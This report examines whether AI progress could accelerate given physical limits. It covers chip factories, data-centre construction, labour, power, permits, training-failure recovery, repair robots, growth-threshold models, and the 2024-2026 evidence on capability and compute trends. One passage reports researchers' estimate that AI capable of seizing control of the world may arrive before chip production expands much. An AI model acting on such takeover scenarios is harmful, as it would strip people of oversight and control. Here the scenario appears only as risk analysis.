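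Such a system could be useful without robots. TSMC already uses smart wearable devices to help teams in different places work together. If an engineer in Taiwan can guide a technician in Arizona this way, AI could eventually guide many technicians at once. TSMC hired more than 9,200 people in 2025, about a tenth of its workforce, so even a modest cut in training time would help it expand. It is less clear whether AI could guide someone through a rare, undocumented fault, and a wrong instruction could damage a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

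The need for experience is therefore a weaker reason to expect slow progress than the limited supply of machines. AI could plausibly spread existing know-how within a few years, and experts can travel to new factories in the meantime, as they did to Arizona, but neither would give ASML more cleanrooms before 2029. AI-guided work would probably first raise yields, shorten repairs and help new factories start up faster. These gains could raise a struggling factory's output by tens of percent, but would add much less at one that already runs well.

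Terafab, a chip factory project by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, may show how quickly a newcomer can acquire this know-how. Musk aims to produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and reach volume production in the second half of 2028, though he says the dates are quite uncertain. Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* reports that TSMC has discussed taking part but insists on running any factory it shares, while Musk wants Terafab to run its own. If Terafab meets its schedule with good yields and mostly inexperienced staff, know-how will look much easier to replace. Success with engineers hired from TSMC or Intel would be weaker evidence, because they would have brought their experience with them.

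## Which steps of building and running data centres still need people?

Software already handles most of the failures that interrupt training in a data centre. People still do most of the work of building the site and installing and repairing the machines. A project also can't go ahead without a power supply and official permission.

### From an empty site to a working cluster

A developer first needs land, permits and a source of electricity. If it wants to use the grid, the utility has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and may have to build new ones. The developer can instead generate power on the site, often with gas turbines. Meta's Prometheus campus near Columbus, Ohio, needs power on the scale of a gigawatt, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

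Construction crews then prepare the ground and put up the building. Electricians install transformers, switches, backup power and cables, while pipefitters install the cooling system. Technicians bring in racks of servers and connect each rack to power, cooling and the network. The largest clusters don't fit in one building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta links more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, through three layers of switches in each building and further connections between buildings.

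Before training starts, engineers test the power and cooling under load and check the chips and connections. Some faults appear only when the whole cluster is working. For example, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs where the storage system turned out to be a bottleneck.

A normal data centre takes two to three years to build, according to Gadget Review's *Meta’s AI Tent Cities Reveal the Desperate State of the Compute Wars*. At Prometheus, Meta instead put some of its servers in six weatherproof tents, each covering 125,000 square feet (about 11,600 square metres), which took only months to build. Wilkins reports in Futurism that the company powers its tents with portable gas turbines. The tents would save no time if the servers in them had to wait years for a grid connection. Meta evidently expected both the building and the power supply to cause delays.

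### Can companies buy their way out of a labour shortage?

Killian (2026) warns in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* that a shortage of skilled workers could slow construction. Electricians are especially scarce. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimates that the US construction industry needs 349,000 additional workers in 2026, but this figure covers all kinds of building.

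Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* describes a 2026 survey in which 58 percent of construction firms said data centres were increasing competition for workers, and 36 percent said they were making jobs harder to fill. Skillit, a company that connects workers with contractors, says data centre jobs pay about 32 percent more than other construction jobs. The workers in highest demand on its platform are carpenters, electricians, heavy equipment operators, concrete workers and general labourers.

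The pay difference can be much larger near a very big project. Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals* relays CNBC's reporting from Abilene, Texas, near the Stargate site tied to OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. A local electrician said that data centres paid at least three times what he could offer, and that one firm had lost 42 workers in a day.

These reports show a shortage, but much of the delay affects homes and small businesses, because data centres can outbid them for workers. Higher wages may add little to the cost of an AI project, since chips are so expensive. If construction labour made up 10 percent of the cost, paying 32 percent more for it would raise the total by about 3 percent.

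Outbidding other employers moves workers without training new ones, so it works less well as data centres grow. If data centres employed 5 percent of a region's electricians, they could double that workforce by hiring about one in twenty of the rest. If they employed 40 percent, they would have to hire two thirds of the rest.

Training more workers takes time. Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor* contrasts traditional four-year apprenticeships with a four-week course that Meta offers. Unions argue that the longer programmes produce better-rounded workers. AI guidance could shorten training, as in chip factories, but people would still do the physical work.

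Machines have begun to take over some of the simplest construction jobs. eWeek's *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* reports that ten autonomous machines are driving nearly 1,000 steel beams a day into the ground at a solar site in Louisiana. The site will help power Hyperion, Meta's largest data centre project. The machines repeat one task in a marked-off outdoor area, which is much easier to automate than wiring a crowded room.

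### Power and equipment

Hiring more electricians wouldn't help a site that has no power supply. Cunningham and colleagues list power as one of several possible limits on future growth in computing power, along with capital and the growth of the wider economy. According to Wilkins, nearly half of the data centres due to open in 2026 had been cancelled or significantly delayed by April of that year. Construction plans are therefore unreliable, but projects can fall behind because of labour, power, equipment, money or local opposition, and we can't tell from the total which matters most.

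On-site turbines avoid the wait for the grid, but someone has to manufacture them, supply them with gas and get permission to run them. As with ASML's machines, paying more can get one buyer a turbine sooner, but it doesn't shorten the wait for everyone else. AI could shorten the planning by finding places with spare grid capacity and helping utilities study connections faster, but it couldn't deliver the transformers.

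Software could also make data centres easier for a grid to serve. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how a site's power use can jump or fall by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs start or stop work at the same moment, straining the grid. Software could make these changes more gradual. If it could also cut power use when other customers' demand peaks, a utility might be able to connect the site before finishing all its new power lines.

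### Public decisions

Local and state governments can delay a project indefinitely or reject it, even if the developer has enough money, workers and electricity. Data centres have drawn criticism for their power and water use, and Under30CEO reports that voters backed several limits on data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants to pause new approvals statewide until there are rules that give residents more say.

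AI can write a permit application in minutes, and it might design a site that uses less water or makes less noise. But officials still have to read the application, hold hearings and vote. If residents oppose the project because they don't trust AI companies, a better application may not change their minds. Cunningham and colleagues expect that political and regulatory constraints could slow AI deployment substantially, even if the technical conditions for acceleration are met.

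If one place refuses a data centre, total construction doesn't necessarily fall, because the developer can build elsewhere. The threat of new rules can even speed up building for a while. A developer who spoke to CNBC expects a rush to finish existing projects. Limits would have a much larger effect if many states adopted them, or if they covered the few places that have power available soon.

### How often does hardware interrupt training?

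Once a cluster is running, the main problem is that thousands of chips usually have to work in step, so if one fails, the whole training run stops. The software then replaces the faulty server with a spare, reloads the last saved copy of the model and repeats any work done since that copy was saved.

In 2024, Meta reported on 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions, one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only three interruptions required significant manual intervention, and the cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Failures took up much less of the run than they had for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a finding that dealing with failures took up 56 percent of that model's training time.

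Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures from Meta, which the table compares with those for Llama 3. The rate for the 32,000-GPU run assumes eight GPUs per server. The last two rows show Meta's estimates.

| Training run | Time between interruptions | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | 3 hours | More than 90 percent |
| Later run, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 95 to 97 percent |
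| 100,000 GPUs, ordinary recovery | 18 minutes | 44 percent |
| 100,000 GPUs, new recovery method | 18 minutes | 80 percent |

The later run was twice as large as Llama 3's but was interrupted only slightly more often. Interruptions per 1,000 servers fell from almost four a day to 2.3, partly because Meta removed malfunctioning GPUs faster.

At 100,000 GPUs, ordinary recovery would take up to ten minutes, more than half the time between failures. Meta's new method divides the GPUs into groups of thousands, each training a full copy of the model on different data. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others keep training. The recovering group copies the current model from them and rejoins. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three.

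Raising the share of time spent training from 44 to 80 percent would be like adding 82 percent more chips, but the real benefit may be smaller. If servers failed at the same rate as in the 32,000-GPU run, a 100,000-GPU cluster would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Ordinary recovery would then leave 80 percent of the time for training. The new method would leave 94 percent, a gain of about 17 percent, which is still large for a software change.

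### Finding the faulty machine

Software finds most faults quickly. Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made training jobs hang. Its diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the remaining cases.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can resume training before the exact cause of a failure is known. When one job hung, the system replaced a group of six suspect machines with spares. After several days, background stress tests showed that two of the six had defective chips. This approach leaves a few good machines idle for a while but lets thousands of others resume training. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached up to 97 percent useful training time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs.

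Many failures can be fixed without touching the hardware. For example, a memory error may crash a program but leave the GPU usable, so restarting the program is enough. In two estimates compared in *Leto* (2026), restarting fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. These estimates differ too much to assume that either applies to other clusters. At ByteDance, undoing a recent code change fixed another 9.2 percent of failures.

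The hardest faults to diagnose occur when a chip calculates the wrong answer without reporting an error. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, such errors and other numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. AI agents could probably take over more of this diagnosis, as Claude did when it traced the cause of the crashing training jobs at Anthropic.

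People also interrupt training on purpose. In ByteDance's records of more than 778,000 jobs, 17.3 percent of incidents were restarts to change the code or data. Automating hardware recovery doesn't remove these interruptions, because they are part of the research.

### Can robots do the repairs?

A faulty server still has to be repaired after it is removed from a training run. IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the supplier. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates repairs that take three to five days, and suggests that they may take longer for hardware in high demand.

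Meta is testing robots for some of this work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, describes two-armed robots that have been practising cable work in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. At Prometheus, other robots fix loose connections by removing and reinserting parts. Meta is also testing a robotic arm that restarts servers, and has a simple device that presses the power button on small computers.

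The cable robots are slower than people and work under supervision. Meta's inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green light from a red one. Workers also complain about the time robots spend charging. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't handle the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, so the newest AI hardware is among the hardest for them to work on.

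One Meta worker guessed that a successful cable robot could remove up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles, but that figure did not come from the trials. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the start-up Exclaim Robotics, says the field has had many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution". Meta says it needs more workers, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*.

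Research prototypes can do more in controlled conditions. Microsoft's *Project Silica robot picking* describes a system in which one arm moves cables out of the way and another plugs a network component into the cleared port. The system worked in experiments, but a live data centre has many more kinds of equipment, and pulling the wrong cable can stop a training run.

Robots are closer to everyday use for inspection. Jacobs reports in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* that Novva Data Centers in Utah uses four-legged robots to check equipment and look for overheating. The robots alert human technicians when they find a problem.

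Faster repairs would add little computing power. Suppose 3 percent of servers break each month and each takes four days to repair. On average, 0.4 percent are out of use, so instant repairs would make only that many more available. Without repairs, about 30 percent would have failed after a year. Data centres therefore need people or machines to make repairs, but a few days' delay usually matters little if they have spares.

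The delay matters more when GPUs work in tightly linked groups, because one failure can put a whole group out of use. With groups of 64, the failure of 0.1 percent of GPUs can leave only 94 percent of the cluster usable. Faster repairs would help, as would software that lets a group keep running without the failed GPU.

### Which delays could AI remove?

AI software alone could shorten site planning, engineering design, start-up tests and fault-finding, and reduce the time that running clusters lose to failures. These improvements could arrive quickly, but they can't multiply the output of a cluster that already spends 95 percent of its time training.

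Construction, wiring, rack installation and repairs need people or machines that can do physical work. AI can schedule crews better and help them avoid mistakes, but greatly reducing the labour needed would require robots that work reliably in tight spaces. Companies would also have to make enough of these robots, though they could automate the most repetitive jobs first.

Public authorities and utilities issue permits and grid approvals, so how much time AI saves on these steps depends on whether they agree to use it and change their procedures. Developers can build while they wait for power, so automating construction may not make a site open sooner. Suppose permits take 9 months, then construction and the grid connection start together and take 24 and 36 months, and installing and testing the servers takes 3 months after that. The site would open after 48 months even if robots halved the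 construction time, because it would still have to wait for the grid connection.

If on-site turbines could provide power in 12 months instead, the site would open after 36 months, and construction would become the bottleneck. Robots that halved the construction time would then cut the total to 24 months, 9 of which would still be spent waiting for permits.

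## How much software and hardware research must be automated together?

Improvements in software and hardware reinforce each other, so AI progress might keep accelerating even if neither could sustain the acceleration alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much software and hardware research AI would have to automate for this to happen. In the paper's main model, automating 17 percent of the tasks in both fields would be enough. But the model assumes that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour, and the 17 percent threshold doesn't depend on how long factories take to build.

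### Technological and economic feedback

The model covers software research, hardware research, general research that makes the rest of the economy more productive, and the production of goods and services. AI can do some share of the tasks in each. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing each dollar of hardware provides, and how much the economy invests in hardware.

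AI labour creates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI labour improves software and chips, which provide more AI labour. In the economic loop, AI labour raises the economy's output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Without AI, a company can reinvest its profits in machines but can't build more workers to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the last. AI weakens this limit because the company can also buy labour with its investment.

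Growth becomes explosive, meaning that it speeds up without limit in the model, if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's tasks that AI can do, and each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1 percent. The four terms give the further increase in AI labour that comes from each sector:

- **Goods and services (fY).** If AI does 10 percent of the tasks, output rises by 0.1 percent, and investment in chips rises with it.
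- **Software research (fS/βS).** Research effort rises by fS percent. Dividing by βS gives the resulting improvement in software.
- **Hardware research (fH/βH).** The same calculation gives the improvement in computing per dollar.
- **General research (fA/((1 − α)βA)).** New ideas make the whole economy more productive. A richer economy also builds more machines, which raise output again. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for this, where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital.

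If the terms add up to 0.5, an initial 1 percent increase in AI labour leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent and so on, for a total of 2 percent. At 0.9, the total is 10 percent. If they add up to more than 1, each round adds more than the one before, so growth keeps speeding up.

The effect of automation therefore rises steeply near the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the same research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks throughout the economy would double its steady growth rate, and that automating 13 percent would make growth explosive.

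### Where is the threshold?

The model uses a β of about 1 for software (βS), 0.2 for hardware (βH) and 3.1 for general research (βA). The inverse of each β corresponds to r, the returns to research effort, so r is about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. If 40 percent of income goes to owners of capital, fully automating a sector would add about 1 to the sum for software, 5 for hardware, 1 for goods and services, and 0.5 for general research.

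The table shows the share of tasks AI would have to do to reach the threshold. The last column repeats the calculation with a less favourable value for hardware.

| Where AI does the tasks | Share needed if βH is 0.2 | Share needed if βH is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Software and hardware research | 17 percent | 29 percent |
| Every sector | 13 percent | 20 percent |
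| Software research only | about 100 percent | about 100 percent |

Automating software research alone reaches the threshold only if AI does all of it, and even then a slightly higher βS would bring the sum below 1. If r for software were 0.5, as estimates that allow for scarce experimental compute suggest, full automation would get only halfway to the threshold, and AI would also have to do about 8 percent of the tasks in the other three sectors.

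### Why does hardware count for so much?

Hardware research has a low β because chips have improved much faster than research effort has grown. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, research effort grew 18-fold from 1971 to 2011, while the number of transistors on a chip grew about a million-fold. That is about 4 doublings of effort and 20 of transistors, or nearly five doublings of output for each doubling of input. Automating a tenth of hardware research therefore adds as much to the sum as automating half of software research.

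In the shorter account of the model, automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in final goods production. With the values above, that ratio is five, and it is about ten only when hardware research is compared with general research.

The less favourable βH of 0.4 comes from the semiconductor industry's productivity, which the same study by Bloom and colleagues also measured. With this value, doubling research effort raises output about 5.6-fold (2.5 doublings) instead of 32-fold. The feedback loop depends on how much AI a dollar of hardware can run, which neither transistor counts nor industry productivity measures directly. But even the less favourable value gives hardware much higher returns than the model assumes for software.

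Part of this advantage may come from machines and materials. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also starts from an r of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research, but lowers it to 3 because it assumes that human thinking makes up 60 percent of those inputs. The other 40 percent includes the trial wafers and measurements that a chip factory needs to test a new process. If the same assumption held in the four-sector model, automating 20 percent of hardware research would mean automating a third of the thinking.

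Forethought then roughly doubles its estimate of r, because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models. It lowers the result to about 4 because ideas will get harder to find, and lowers it again because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits. Forethought still expects r to be comfortably above 1. Returns would have to fall far below past levels to change that conclusion, which could happen if the industry has to replace its current technology.

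### A simulation that reaches infinity in six years

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, which makes the sum about 1.3. Roughly three quarters of the amount above 1 comes from hardware, even though AI does only 5 percent of hardware research. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years.

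Crossing the threshold does not determine how soon output would become infinite. If the first doubling of output takes a year and each later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into five years, but at 99 percent they take a century. According to the shorter account, an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to reach infinite output, and the six-year result is a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

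Ord points out that models of this kind measure how much AI labour the available computing power can provide, so what grows to infinity is labour rather than intelligence itself. He calls this outcome a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes AI smarter.

### What if human tasks become bottlenecks?

The main model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so enough work on automated tasks can make up for slow human ones, as in the earlier weak-link calculations. If the elasticity is below 1, adding AI labour gradually makes further AI labour less useful, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call "endogenous dampening".

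For example, suppose AI does half the tasks in a sector and the elasticity is 0.5. When there is as much AI labour as human labour, 1 percent more AI labour raises output by 0.5 percent. The gain falls to 0.09 percent when there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour, and to 0.01 percent when there is a hundred times as much. At that point the sector contributes almost nothing to the feedback loop, even though half its tasks are automated.

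In an extension of their model, they find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. With an elasticity of σ, AI labour keeps its influence on output only if the human share of tasks eventually shrinks at

(1 − σ) × the growth rate of AI labour

If human labour is constant, this relationship is the same as in Tadepalli's model. If σ is 0.5, the human share has to halve in a year when AI labour grows fourfold, and fall by three quarters in a year when it grows 16-fold. Automation would therefore have to speed up as AI labour grows faster.

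Under these conditions, AI progress would not keep accelerating if the industry automated 17 percent of software and hardware research and then stopped. The low thresholds are much more useful for showing where automation would have the largest effect than for predicting what happens once human work becomes the bottleneck.

### Do factory delays enter the model?

The condition compares the sizes of gains and losses but doesn't include how long a factory or power line takes to build. It therefore gives a chip improvement that reaches data centres in a month the same weight as one that takes five years. The shorter account lists "physical constraints on building compute" among the factors that will affect whether explosive growth happens and how fast.

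Delays may leave the threshold unchanged but still greatly affect how fast AI labour grows. Suppose AI does 26 percent of hardware research and nothing else, so the sum is 1.3, and each trip around the loop takes three years. If the first trip doubles the amount of AI labour, the second brings 1.3 doublings, the third 1.7 and the fourth 2.2. AI labour grows about fivefold in six years and about 70-fold in twelve. Growth accelerates, but according to Ord's analysis it can't become infinite in a finite time as long as the trips don't get shorter.

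A three-year delay is too long for software and for new chip designs that existing factories can print. But if the software loop is only just strong enough, as in the model, progress may depend on the slower hardware gains. A realistic forecast would need a separate delay for each kind of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues say their model still needs separate software and hardware sectors, among other extensions. They also want to use data to measure whether economic feedback is strong enough.

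### How likely is each loop to sustain acceleration?

Forethought estimates how likely each of the three loops is to keep AI progress accelerating once AI has automated all the work in it. The estimates are rough and leave out regulation and other human decisions to slow down. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues combine these estimates with the main delays and with estimates of how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits.

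| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a model | About 50 percent | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adopt new technology and print chips | About 65 percent | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80 percent | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

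The software loop is the fastest, since researchers can test some changes within a day, but it is also the least likely to sustain acceleration because they may run out of good ideas. New chip factories take years to build, but a second factory can produce as many chips as the first without any new ideas.

When several loops operate together, Forethought adds their values of r. If software had an r of 0.6 and chip technology 0.7, neither would be enough for acceleration alone, but their sum of 1.3 would be. The four-sector condition uses the same kind of sum but also allows for partial automation. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together and 90 percent for all three loops.

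If the loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one of the first two was strong enough would already be about 83 percent. Forethought gives a lower figure because the same problem could weaken several loops. For example, both chip loops would be weaker if extra compute stopped making AI more capable, and all three loops would be weaker if smarter AI didn't help much with research.

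These probabilities are compatible with very different futures. Davidson and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that software improves about a thousand-fold in a rapid burst and then slows, with a second acceleration years later as AI transforms the chip industry. They also describe a gradual version, in which acceleration needs all three loops and starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024. In their fastest version, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and AI finds ways to shorten delays in chipmaking before the software gains run out.

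### Could robots make chip production grow by itself?

The case for the third loop starts with constant returns to scale, which means that twice as much of every input produces twice as much output. If a million robots, with the necessary mines and factories, can build another million robots and their equipment in a year, two million can build two million more the next year. The number of robots would double every year without new inventions.

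This gives steady exponential growth, with an r of exactly 1. For growth to accelerate, the robots also have to improve. If they find better ways to make robots, each doubling takes less time. Scarcer raw materials would make each doubling take longer, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

Human history provides a partial precedent. The world's population doubled in the 140 years to 1900, again in the 60 years to 1960 and again in the 40 years to 2000. More people produced more food and more ideas, which supported still more people. According to 80,000 Hours, this feedback loop later broke because population stopped growing in line with the economy. Companies could restore it by building robots whenever robots earned more than they cost.

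80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI analysis in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. It also suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots if converted. However many robots were built, people would remain the bottleneck unless the robots could do almost every physical job, including the cable work that Meta's machines still struggle with.

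Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about production in their review of growth models. In these models, fully automating production greatly raises economic growth even if people still do all the research. Automating research speeds up this increase but may not be enough to cause it alone. This is consistent with the four-sector model, in which software research alone only just reaches the threshold, though that model's results for hardware are more optimistic.

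### Why many economists expect slower growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that explosive growth is possible in standard economic models. But they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. Even 4.7 percent a year would double the economy in 15 years. They have also bet that US economic growth per person will stay below 15 percent every year through 2033.

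Their main argument is that several assumptions must all hold at once. AI has to automate work quickly across the economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on what it makes. If people instead spend their extra income on land or on services they want from other people, output can't grow as fast as AI labour. Companies must also expect enough customers to justify investing in new production. ASML, for example, is cautious about building factories for a boom that may end.

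80,000 Hours argues that many sceptical economists treat AI as a tool for workers instead of a replacement for them. This is a weak reply to Moll and Imas, who include the replacement of labour in their models but doubt that it will soon affect the whole economy. Their objection is also more about economic output than AI capability. In the four-sector model, software and hardware research could cross the threshold even if AI did no other work. But companies would still have to keep buying chips for better chip designs to lead to more AI labour.

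The models differ widely. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and economic growth reaches 15 percent a year. That is very fast but far from a singularity, even though Korinek also co-wrote the paper with the 13 percent threshold. The scenario covers only cognitive work and ends in 2030, so it doesn't show what would happen later.

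### Could AI transform the world before it transforms chipmaking?

Hardware could also matter less because it arrives too late. Greenblatt and Mallen, who study risks from advanced AI, argue that a large increase in chip production would require new factories, which take a long time to build. Assuming that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they estimate about a 60 percent chance that developers build AI capable of seizing control of the world without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its existing trend.

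A commenter on their essay objected that hardware production has always grown more slowly than algorithms have improved. The commenter argued that past AI progress already reflects this difference, so it gives no reason to expect software to pull away from hardware in future. Greenblatt answered that software might pull away once AI supplied the research labour, and put the chance that software alone could produce a very large acceleration at roughly 50 percent. Both agree that new factories are slow to build, but they disagree about whether software progress still needs them.

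Energy supply would limit even a successful production loop. 80,000 Hours notes that AI data centres use about 1 percent of the world's electricity. If that amount doubled every year, it would exceed today's total electricity supply within seven years. Robots could also build power stations, but they would first have to expand the mines, turbine plants and solar factories that supply them.

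## Did faster growth in computing power speed up AI progress in the mid-2020s?

AI progress very probably sped up in 2024, but the training compute behind the best models seems to have grown no faster than before. AI companies did buy far more computing power in the mid-2020s than ever before, but compute had already been growing exponentially for more than a decade. Compute could explain the speedup only if its growth rate had also risen, and by enough to account for the difference.

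Capability scores tend to rise by a fixed number of points each time developers multiply training compute by ten, so the pace of progress depends on how fast compute grows. If a developer uses 10 units of compute one year, 100 the next and 1,000 the year after, its scores rise at a steady pace, even though it adds more compute every year. To make them rise faster, it would have to increase its compute more than tenfold a year.

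### Did AI progress speed up?

The best evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the highest score achieved so far from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 record-setting scores and found that the fit was best with a change of slope on April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards, almost 90 percent faster.

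The size and date of the change are uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent ranges are 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. When Epoch repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data, two lines beat a single line in 80 to 90 percent of samples, depending on the statistical test. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, points out that real accelerations may be more gradual.

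Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to older results and checked which ones best predicted the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, had improved at a constant rate. Several accelerating curves predicted the other three measures about equally well, so Epoch couldn't tell how fast progress had become.

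For the time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives shorter doubling times for periods that start later:

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The last figure is the least certain because it rests on the fewest models. In March 2026, METR also corrected the horizons of recent models downward by up to 20 percent, so the true doubling time since 2024 is probably somewhat longer than 89 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of the same update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. According to Globaia, a website that tracks AI trends, METR's data up to April 2026 give a doubling time of 129 days since 2023,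 so the estimate for that period has hardly changed.

The time horizons of individual models are also very uncertain. In the data that Epoch AI used, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4.8 hours, with a range from 1.8 to 20 hours. By April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. We therefore can't use time horizons to determine whether progress sped up again later in 2026.

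### A second speed-up at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that it did, at least at that company. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and included unreleased models. Globaia reports that the models' scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

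The speed-up falls to 1.4-fold when METR adds other companies' models. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind the leaders in 2025 and spent part of the following year catching up. But it could be too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look more exceptional than it was.

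The best score in the industry is weaker evidence of a second speed-up. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. But the score jumped in November, and a single release can change a 15-month average a lot.

We therefore have two changes to explain, one across the industry in 2024 and a less certain one since late 2025, and they may have different causes.

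### Did compute grow faster too?

The answer depends on which compute we count. Spending on data centres can grow at a very different rate from the compute that goes into each model, although news reports often treat the spending as a measure of that compute.

| What is growing | Growth | Did the growth rate rise in the mid-2020s? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4 to 5-fold a year since 2010 | No sign of it |
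| World's stock of AI chips | About 3.3-fold a year | Possibly |
| Largest computing clusters | About 2.5-fold a year, 2019 to 2025 | No clear change |
| Capital spending by four big technology companies | Flat in 2023, then up by more than half a year | Yes |

The figures for training compute and the chip stock come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They note that there is little data on the training compute of models since 2024, so a recent change could have gone unnoticed. But growth did not speed up across the largest runs with public estimates. Epoch AI lists about 3.1 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 in May 2020, 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. That is growth of about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

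Claude Mythos Preview may have been larger still. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that model, speculates from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that the company trained it with around 10^27 operations. Even that would roughly match the long-run trend.

Some of the best models didn't follow the trend. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, but it scored 150 on the ECI, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

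The stock of chips may have started growing faster. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering only Nvidia chips since 2019, was about 2.3-fold a year. The newer estimate of 3.3-fold covers a more recent period and includes other manufacturers, so some of the difference may come from the wider coverage. A larger stock also doesn't necessarily mean larger training runs, since companies use most of their chips to run experiments, generate data and serve customers.

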